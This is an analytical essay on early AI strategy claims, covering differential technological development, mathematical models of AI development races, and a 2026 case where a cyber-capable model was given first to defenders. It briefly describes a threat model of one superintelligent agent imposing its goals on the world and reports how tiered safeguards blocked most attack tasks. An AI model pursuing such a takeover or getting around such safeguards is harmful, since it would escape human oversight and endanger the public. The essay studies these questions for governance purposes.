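# Early strategic claims about advanced AI that held up through the deep learning era

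## Early AI strategy research and how to test its claims

Early AI strategy research began around 2000 as an attempt to work out how advanced artificial intelligence would change the world and how people should prepare. Very few people took part, and none of them knew how such AI would be built. Six of their claims became well known: that society should develop protective technology before dangerous technology, that competition between developers erodes safety, that too much gets released when many actors can each decide independently, that AI developers should expect theft, that computing hardware offers a point of control, and that states will intervene. All six now read like descriptions of current events, which is some evidence of foresight. But a claim can also hold up because it was vague or because everybody already believed it, and telling these cases apart requires carefully checking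 who said what, and when.

### Who did the work

This kind of work is usually called macrostrategy, meaning research on how large-scale choices made now affect humanity's long-term prospects. Much of it happened at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Sandberg (2024), in his insider's history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the term emerged only in the institute's later years, although the idea had been there from the start.

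Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the institute, built his July 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* around the field's main working tool, the crucial consideration. This is an argument that, once taken into account, overturns a person's earlier conclusion about where to direct their efforts. Bostrom's slides illustrate the idea with a series of arguments about whether to fund an invented technology called X-Tech. We should fund it, because it has medical and industrial uses. But we should not, because it could also yield weapons of mass destruction. But we should, because if responsible people hold back, irresponsible ones will build it. But we should not, because we are already ahead, and more money only shortens the time left to prepare. But we should start a large project now, because nobody will prepare seriously until one is under way. The slide then gives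 two more reversals and ends with an ellipsis.

This is armchair reasoning, and openly so. No experiment settles anything at any step, and one more step can flip the advice.

Two organisations did most of the early research on AI strategy. The older was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. For several years it mainly wrote for the public and courted intellectuals. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later funded MIRI, dates MIRI's shift to highly theoretical technical research to 2013, the year MIRI took its present name.

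The other was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It opened in 2005 on a grant from the IT entrepreneur James Martin that could fund a few people for three years, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In practice these were Bostrom and three salaried researchers, who spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because academic grants were available for it. The move to AI was unplanned. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, which are ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg dates the start of the institute's pivot to AI to a conference in January 2011, so the field's leading institution spent its first five years mostly on other subjects.

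Individuals around these two included Carl Shulman, who wrote with Bostrom on races between AI projects and later on the moral status of digital minds, and the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate who disagreed with Bostrom on several central points. Much of the argument took place on blogs.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts total spending on AI safety in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI and split roughly evenly between them. FHI's half went to strategy, so the world spent roughly $0.9 million on it that year. These figures are rough and cover only organisations that explicitly worked on risks from superintelligence, but the field would still be small after any plausible correction. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time workers,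 which commenters on the post thought was too low. Dedicated macrostrategy has grown much less. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses in *Macrostrategy research* that only dozens of people do it with AI in mind.

### How they expected AI to arrive

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers several routes to minds far beyond the human level. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, lists AI, sped-up emulations of human brains, genetic enhancement of people, brain-machine interfaces and vast networks of humans and machines. Bostrom thought AI was the most likely route, but at that point the term specified little about how such a system would be built. In a September 2014 interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014), he said that software engineering, neuroscience, statistics, hardware design, machine learning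 and robotics might all contribute to it, and he gave machine learning no special weight.

Nick Bostrom held that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of experts he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The respondents expected superintelligence within 30 years after that.

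Bostrom had firmer views about the late stages of AI development. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarises the argument that drew most attention: AI could go very quickly from roughly human-level to far more intelligent, and the result could be one extremely powerful agent with goals at odds with ours. A single project might then get so far ahead that it could impose its aims on the world. Hanson disagreed. He argued, in a passage that Brundage quotes, that intelligence is just our name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many good parts, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of everyone else.

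If superintelligence was going to be a designed agent, it made sense to recruit people who could reason about designs. In a short essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Bostrom called research on controlling superintelligence "tiny but burgeoning" and thought it most needed mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and maybe philosophers. AI Impacts notes that MIRI's 2014 technical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning.

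### What deep learning changed

Deep learning turned out to be the route to advanced AI that mattered. It produces software by training a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and often nobody can say what they are.

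Deep learning was already an old method when it won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Over the following decade, researchers found that neural networks kept improving, fairly predictably, as they added weights, data and compute (the processing power used to train and run AI). Adding more of these is called scaling. Language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, became useful for a very wide range of tasks mostly by getting bigger. Training the largest ones became too expensive for universities, so the most advanced work moved to the handful of rich companies that could pay for it.

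The early strategists can't fairly be blamed for missing this. Sandberg describes the machine learning results of the 2010s as surprising even to field insiders, and the record supports him. Brundage's review includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, among the sceptics. In January 2015, Bengio suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of growing complexity and that anyone's view on the matter was an informed guess.

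The shift replaced the placeholders in strategic arguments with specifics. "An AI project" became a company with investors and rivals. Its main input became specialised chips, which people can count, tax, smuggle or refuse to sell. Its main product became a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, which are very expensive to produce but can be copied for very little. Someone writing about AI in 2005 could not have fitted an argument to these details, so if the argument still works once they are filled in, that is some evidence for it.

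### Two periods

The date of a claim matters when testing it. The early period runs from roughly 2000 to 2014 and ends with *Superintelligence*. The second wave runs from 2015 to about 2020, and its authors wrote with deep learning in mind.

The change was abrupt by academic standards. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and a group of researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which became a landmark of the more practical technical work. MIRI added a machine learning agenda in May of that year. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up a programme on AI governance. In a talk that year, Dafoe (2017) called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy", citing rapid progress and experts who thought superhuman AI in strategically important domains might be two decades off. People in this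 second group were extrapolating from progress they could observe. Their work was valuable and could still go wrong, but it was easier than forecasting in 2003, and their correct claims deserve less credit as foresight.

People now tend to call both groups "early". Bostrom's 2017 paper "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", for instance, can seem much older than it is because it deals with a question that became heated only after ChatGPT.

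The boundary of the early period is blurry in both directions. Deep learning's breakthrough came two years before the period ended, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had already spoken at FHI's conference in January 2011, so an Oxford author in 2013 had hints that an author in 2003 lacked. A publication date can also be later than the claim itself. Müller and Bostrom published the full version of their survey in 2016, but a short version came out in 2014, and Bostrom was quoting its results that September. A claim should be dated by the earliest text in which it appears.

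### Four questions

A claim is durable here if someone stated it before the outcome was known, later events support it, and it still bears on decisions. Four questions determine whether each of the six claims meets that standard.

1. When did someone first state it in a form that events could check?
2. By what mechanism should it have worked?
3. What did events show?
4. What would have counted against it?

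Testing an early claim starts with checking what it said as well as when it was made. Bostrom's slides of July 2014 include a list of "very tentative signposts", things a person who cares about the long-term future should want more or less of, and the entry for computer hardware is "No". This is a view about whether faster hardware is good for the world, though a generous reader in 2026 could take it as an early call to control the supply of chips. The idea that governments could steer AI by deciding who gets the hardware is a separate claim, and its first appearance has to be dated separately.

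The mechanism matters because a prediction can come true for reasons other than the ones given for it. Suppose someone forecast that states would take charge of AI because generals feared falling behind, but states did so because voters were angry about lost jobs. The forecast would look good, but anyone who used its reasoning to predict what states would do next would probably be wrong.

Advice is harder to check against events than a prediction is, because advice such as "Develop protective technology first" cannot come true. Events can still show whether its assumptions held, for example whether anyone is able to change the order in which technologies arrive.

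The last question matters most. Bostrom's argument that one project might leave all others behind could have been proved wrong, and Hanson had said in advance why he expected a different outcome. The principle of differential technological development, which holds that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, is harder to test. Brundage found it "hard to disagree with" and complained that the book gave little guidance on which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. A principle that nobody can disagree with will hold up whatever happens, so only a more specific version that could have failed should get credit for holding up.

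People picked these six claims in hindsight because they had lasted. The same researchers made other forecasts that failed, and a fair judgement of their methods has to count those too. The researchers also got little correction along the way, and someone working in 2006 could be wrong for ten years without finding out. 80,000 Hours warns people considering a career in this kind of research that they often won't be able to check their conclusions against reality.

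The answers give a short verdict on each claim, covering its date, whether its mechanism operated, the state of the evidence, and how easily the claim could have been wrong.

### True, useful, original

Suppose a claim passes all four. It is then true, or near enough. Two other things people would like to conclude do not follow.

One test of a claim is whether it was useful, meaning that a person who believed it would have acted differently and done better. Brundage thought the principle of differential technological development was sound, but he could not see what a research funder should do in practice to follow it. Usefulness also depends on timing, since a correct warning doesn't help if it arrives after the decision.

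Crediting a claim to this research requires estimating its counterfactual contribution, the difference the research made compared with what would have happened without it. Brundage called Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity worthy, but pointed out that calls to build values into the design and governance of technology, including AI, were not new. If others were already making a claim, or would have made it within a year or two, the early researchers may have been right without adding much.

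Claims of credit in this field come mostly from people with a stake in them. *Macrostrategy Research Group*, a page on the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) own site, states that many of the field's core concepts originated with the institute's scholars. A case study submitted to the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, credits work at FHI with many of the core concepts behind AI alignment, and universities write such documents to score well. 80,000 Hours vouches for macrostrategy's "track record of influence" on a page meant to attract people to the field. These incentives don't make the statements false. Sandberg, who also had reason to boast, is more careful. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and says that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor and that outside associates often did most of the field building.

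Some insiders have publicly questioned the field's output. In an August 2020 post collected under the EA Forum's *Macrostrategy*, Max Daniel asked what major new insights such research had found since 2015. The post drew 56 comments. Establishing who deserves credit for an insight takes stronger evidence than the memories of the people involved: a dated text, a decision that someone can trace back to it, and a search for anyone who made the same claim earlier.

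## Developing protective technology before dangerous technology

The oldest of the six claims is differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom (2002) introduced it in *Existential Risks*, a long survey in which it takes up little more than a page.

### The argument of 2002

Bostrom first argued that bans on technology are unreliable. If a technology is feasible and promises large profits, somebody will probably build it, because the world has many independent powers and limited ways of monitoring them. An imperfect ban can still be good enough when each violation does little harm, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, but not when a single violation could destroy humanity. His example was self-replicating nanobots, hypothetical bacteria-sized machines that could eat or poison the biosphere. He acknowledged that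 bans are more likely to work when a technology needs rare materials or large manufacturing plants, a point that later mattered for AI chips.

He went on to say that people can influence how fast each technology develops and perhaps which one comes first. With nanotechnology, that means deploying defences before many independent powers can attack, since it is extremely hard to contain a secret that many people share. With biotechnology, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

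Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even if humanity will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible, so long as research continues, it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. He was responding to the objection, which scientists tend to raise, that if one funder stops paying for a line of research, another will pay for it anyway. He observed that scientists almost never call it futile to increase their funding, although the same argument would apply. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the EA Forum, quotes these passages at length.

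The 2002 paper treats advances that help attackers and defenders equally as "neutral" for security, though they may be worth having for other reasons, such as protection against natural hazards. But Bostrom made an exception for advances by countries "we identify as responsible", which are good to the extent that they increase our lead over potential enemies. This exception is large because every government considers itself responsible, so two rivals could both read the paper and conclude that they should hurry.

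### What closing the gap is worth

The principle concerns the time between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the arrival of a defence against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this gap is 12 months and that each month without a defence carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all 12 months is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so the total risk is about 46%. In general, with a monthly risk *p* and a gap of *g* months, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*g*.

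| What people do | Gap | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 46% |
| Delay offence by 6 months and speed up defence by 4 | 2 months | 10% |
| Speed up both by 4 months | 12 months | 46% |
| Speed up defence by 4 months and offence by 3 | 11 months | 43% |
| Speed up offence by 4 months by mistake | 16 months | 56% |

In this model, delaying the offence by a month helps exactly as much as advancing the defence by a month, so a funder who cannot slow anything down can still help. Speeding up everything equally makes no difference. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said much the same about progress in general. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum introduction, he imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. He says the nineteenth century would be a lot more fun, but in the long run all the same things would happen a hundred years sooner.

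The model is crude because it assumes that the danger starts on one day, stays constant and stops on another. Real defences are developed in stages, and they protect people only once they are in use.

### The advice on superintelligence

After stating the principle, Bostrom listed technologies that seemed especially worth promoting because they would reduce many risks at once. The first was superintelligence. "Getting superintelligence early is desirable", he wrote, because it would help with the other dangers. It could advise on policy and speed up work on defences against nanobots, which would shorten the period of vulnerability. Superintelligence had dangers of its own, but humanity would have to face those at some point anyway, and getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them.

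Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology is stronger than it now sounds. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10% risk, and that a superintelligence that turns out well would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 28%. Under these assumptions, developing superintelligence first is safer whatever the two numbers are.

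However, developing superintelligence first is safer only if its risk is the same whenever it arrives. Suppose waiting gives researchers time to cut that risk from 20% to 10%. Then the total risk with nanotechnology first is 19%, slightly lower than with superintelligence first. So the 2002 advice depended on how much safer superintelligence would become with more preparation, which the passage doesn't discuss.

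Bostrom had changed his emphasis by 2014. He still wanted superintelligence to come before other very dangerous technologies, and *Superintelligence* repeats that the technology would virtually eliminate risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. But he now distinguished risks that build up while the world stays in some condition from risks that come with a single transition. Delaying superintelligence by a year adds a tiny amount of asteroid risk but gives people more time to learn how to control it. The slides from his July 2014 talk fit this view by marking faster computer hardware as undesirable, whereas in 2002 he had listed information technology among the things to pursue "as vigorously as possible".

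Tomasik (2015) went further in *Differential intellectual progress as a positive-sum project*, suggesting that advancing technology may be harmful on balance, with plenty of exceptions. He worried that society would create extremely powerful tools, above all AI, before working out how to use them. In July 2026 six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for superintelligence to be developed over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. Kokotajlo's reason, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), was that delay would give society more time to prepare.

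The principle held up, but its most important application has since been reversed. A person who had followed the 2002 paper to the letter would have spent the next decade speeding up AI. Events have not proved that this would have been a mistake, since nobody has yet built a superintelligence. But people who now praise the principle for its foresight about AI usually mean that safety research should stay ahead of AI capabilities. Bostrom did not give that advice about AI when he introduced the principle, so the 2002 paper deserves credit for a good way of asking the question, not for the answer people now admire, which came later.

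### Later versions

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the institute that became MIRI, gave the AI safety version of this principle its own name, "differential intellectual progress". They recommended putting intellectual progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. They extended the principle beyond technology because they thought a good outcome also depended on first solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value. For AI, they advised that work on safety should outpace work on capabilities. This version can be tested by comparing the two rates.

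Ten years later, in 2022, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute tried to turn the principle into something governments and funders could use. In *Differential technology development*, they pointed out that the concept had circulated only within a limited community. They traced it to *Superintelligence*, but it had appeared twelve years before that book. They named three kinds of technology to advance: defences against a dangerous technology, safety features that make it less harmful, and substitutes that do the same job at lower risk. They gave low-emission energy as an example of a policy that already works this way. Their paper at least begins to answer Brundage's complaint about the lack of guidance.

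The version that reached the most people came from outside the field, in Vitalik Buterin's November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wanted more technology that makes attack harder, in physical security, public health, computer security and the spread of information. Bostrom's strategy was both to slow dangerous technology and to speed up protective technology. Buterin focused almost entirely on speeding up protective technology, because slowing requires somebody with the power to choose what to slow, and he feared concentrated power almost as much as he feared AI.

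Vitalik Buterin had argued for accelerating defensive technology, but in a January 2025 follow-up he considered what to do if superintelligence was only a few years away and defences could not be ready in time. He suggested legal liability first and, if that proved too weak, the ability to slow AI development in an emergency by cutting the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "safety progress" from "capability restraint". The distinction is useful because a person can favour one and doubt that anybody could carry out the other.

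### A safety method that made a product

Training from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that also made AI more capable. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach an AI system goals that are hard to write down. A person looks at two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second neural network learns to predict these choices. The system then practises by trial and error, with the predictor's score as its reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

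Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI safer, since a system that pursues a badly specified goal is one of the field's oldest worries. But the method also makes language models much more pleasant to use. When OpenAI applied it to a model with 1.3 billion weights, human evaluators preferred the results to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, and its release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment. Some safety researchers concluded that safety research had sped up the race to build more advanced AI.

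Christiano defended the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a January 2023 essay, "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research". He argued that researchers would struggle to study harder safety problems without first trying the simple solution. He thought the commercial effect was small, since training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well and companies would soon have adopted human feedback anyway. He also argued that holding the method back would have hidden how capable models already were, so the world would have noticed later and more abruptly. He did not claim that all progress on RLHF was progress on safety.

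This is a reasonable defence, though it comes from the person with the most reason to offer one. His strongest point is that companies would soon have developed the method without safety researchers. If so, those researchers deserve little blame for the acceleration, but also little credit for the safety. Applying the principle requires knowing how many months the work added to each side, which nobody has measured. The case may belong in the fourth row of the table, where defence gains slightly more than offence, or in the third, where nothing changes. The work could even have widened the gap.

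### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic ran something close to a deliberate trial of the principle. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April that it would not release the model generally. Instead, eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. It expected similar capabilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to have them first. It also wrote that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, which is nearly the same as Bostrom's exception for responsible countries.

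On 2 June, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June, it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026), so the first organisations given access had a head start of nine weeks. However, Fable 5 blocked cybersecurity tasks and passed such requests to an older model (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The more important deadline was therefore the day attackers could run an equally capable model without a block.

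Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of that date. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. If Mythos was typical, the defenders' lead ended between August and November.

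In its update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the public count for open-source software on that date, the nearest one to the end of the nine weeks. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain 281 projects, and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. Of the 530 flaws in the more serious categories, maintainers had patched 75. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches, or 12%. So about 85% of the open-source patches known in November came after 22 May.

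Critics think even this is too favorable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, and Poireault (2026) repeated that number in the trade press in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two tallies and found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch. The larger number is the better measure of protection. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has a commercial interest in the subject, as does Anthropic.

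Neither number includes what the partners fixed in their own products, which is probably the larger part. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws from the whole project between April and July, but it doesn't give the number the partners repaired, so the total number of fixes in the window is unknown. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected early on, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the rest. Some secrecy was unavoidable, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but that is a weaker reason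 for withholding totals.

The head start sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. Anthropic admitted in May that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Many reports also wasted maintainers' time. Cornelißen says that the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, spent hours on five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos and ended up with one, of low severity. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project and checks every finding before he reports it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of his 120 findings.

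Publishing a patch can even help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model had turned Firefox security fixes, published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. In terms of the model above, defence arrives when users install the update. VulnCheck has found attackers using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have acted in time, or most of the flaws may never have been much use to anyone.

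### Which side does a technology help?

The standard objection is that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be dangerous and which protective. In an example from Bostrom's paper, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A funder sorting projects into dangerous and protective would have put pest control in neither group. Assessments within the field have also differed. In 2002, Bostrom counted information technology and the enhancement of human intelligence among the safe bets. Thirteen years later, Tomasik listed cognitive enhancement among the areas where it is unclear whether faster progress would be good or bad, and computer hardware among the things that are probably bad to accelerate. Mistakes also have serious consequences, as the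 last row of the table shows.

Sandbrink and colleagues reply that forecasting is sometimes possible and that perfect foresight is unnecessary. It is clear, for example, that protective masks don't help the attacker. Funders can also wait until a technology's effects become visible, since it may still be worth speeding up the defence while the harmful technology is spreading. This is right, but it narrows the principle, which works well for technologies with one obvious use and badly for general-purpose ones, especially AI.

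The Mythos case suggests a different reply, which is to control who can use a technology rather than classify it as protective or dangerous. The same model finds flaws for people who will repair them and people who will exploit them. Anthropic only had to decide who should have it first. By October it was offering vetted security teams several levels of access. The Hacker News reports that in one test, the safeguards on the defensive level blocked 46 of 50 attack tasks, while the level for professional penetration testers blocked none. This kind of control works only while a few developers have the capability and can keep others from copying it, so it gives defenders a lead of months.

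The specific version of the claim would have failed if open-weight models had matched Mythos within days, or if defenders with early access had found nothing worth fixing. Neither happened, so people can sometimes change the order in which attackers and defenders get a capability, as Bostrom said in 2002. There is much less evidence that doing so prevented harm.

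## How competition erodes safety

A developer that holds back a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, gives its rivals time to catch up. If developers fear this enough, they will test less and release sooner, even if they would all prefer to go slowly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. The model belongs to the early period because it dates from October 2013, although later work, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), tends to cite the 2016 journal version.

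### The model

A number of teams, *n*, race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

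A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. Another parameter, *µ*, sets how much skill matters relative to skipping precautions. When *µ* is large, skill matters most, but when it is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

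Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. A win is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's win would have been worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains it *se*. The total gain is ε*se*/*µ*.
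- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now less safe by ε. The loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain from cutting further no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. If *µ* is at least *en*, no team gains by cutting safety, so everyone chooses full safety. For two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with *µ* = 1, safety is 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the risk is 80%.

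Next, suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but nobody else's. Its best safety level is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. For two bitter rivals (*n* = 2, *e* = 1), this is *x*/2. When *µ* = 1, the stronger team has an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety level is 1/3 and the average risk is 67%.

Finally, suppose every team knows everything. The leader's safety then depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team has to undercut the leader's safety, *s*, by more than Δ, so its own AI would work with a probability below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, again up to 1. Two bitter rivals with *µ* = 1 are on average 1/3 apart, and the risk is again 67%.

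The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Nobody knows the value of *µ* for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model's useful results are that less enmity always lowers the risk and having fewer teams usually does. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust, merging projects and favouring technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

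### Why knowledge raises the risk

The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. Cutting precautions hurts a team only if it wins. A team that doesn't know how capable it is has a fair chance of winning and so has something to lose, while a team that knows it is weak would rarely have won anyway and gives up little by cutting precautions.

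When capabilities are private, the risk is therefore high only if every team is weak, because otherwise a stronger, more careful team wins. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if a rival is close behind. As *µ* grows, the chance that all *n* teams are weak shrinks like 1/*µⁿ*, while the chance that the top two are close shrinks only like 1/*µ*, so public knowledge is the worst case in the second row of the table. With less enmity, the order can reverse, as in the third row.

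Armstrong and colleagues thought the case of total ignorance came close to describing AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or how to build it. This is no longer true, since developers publish test scores with each new system and have a fair idea of how much additional compute will improve performance. Taken literally, their model implies that AI development has become more dangerous since 2013 merely because the competitors understand it better.

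### What later models changed

This implication depends on the unrealistic assumption that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in its model of two rival states, where "decisiveness" is how much a lead raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, neglecting safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states stay careful. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In one example, where capability ranges from 0 to 1.44, the threshold is the level of decisiveness at which a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, public knowledge is safer because states that discover a wide gap compete less hard.

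They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because companies in second and third place release models too. If both sides' precautions count equally, each side's caution holds back only itself, but its rival shares the benefit. For two bitter rivals who know nothing and have *µ* = 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

The 2013 model also implies that a close race is the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that this depends on who is behind. In their model, states can use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind gives up, but a capable state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy takes the risk of using the technology early. If that state catches up, the shared risk falls. In the same model, making a technology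 safer can backfire, because states are then willing to use versions they would otherwise have avoided.

In two 2026 models, competitors sometimes want to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did. When they can't see whether the others have stopped, each waits for another to stop first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes conditions under which self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. So the basic result of 2013 has survived, but the advice about secrecy has not. Whether rivals should see each other's progress depends on how far apart they are and how much a small lead is worth.

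All these models assume that people calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, watched 172 pairs of real people race. In each round, a player could choose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more money. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not play more safely under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

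In a post hoc analysis of the data, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker, since being behind made a statistically significant difference in one version of that analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The experiment also left out the central feature of the 2013 model, which is that a reckless player endangers others.

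### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' written safety policies are a better test, because they set out in advance how a developer will respond to its competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its framework for dangerous capabilities that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards on the more protective side. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause.

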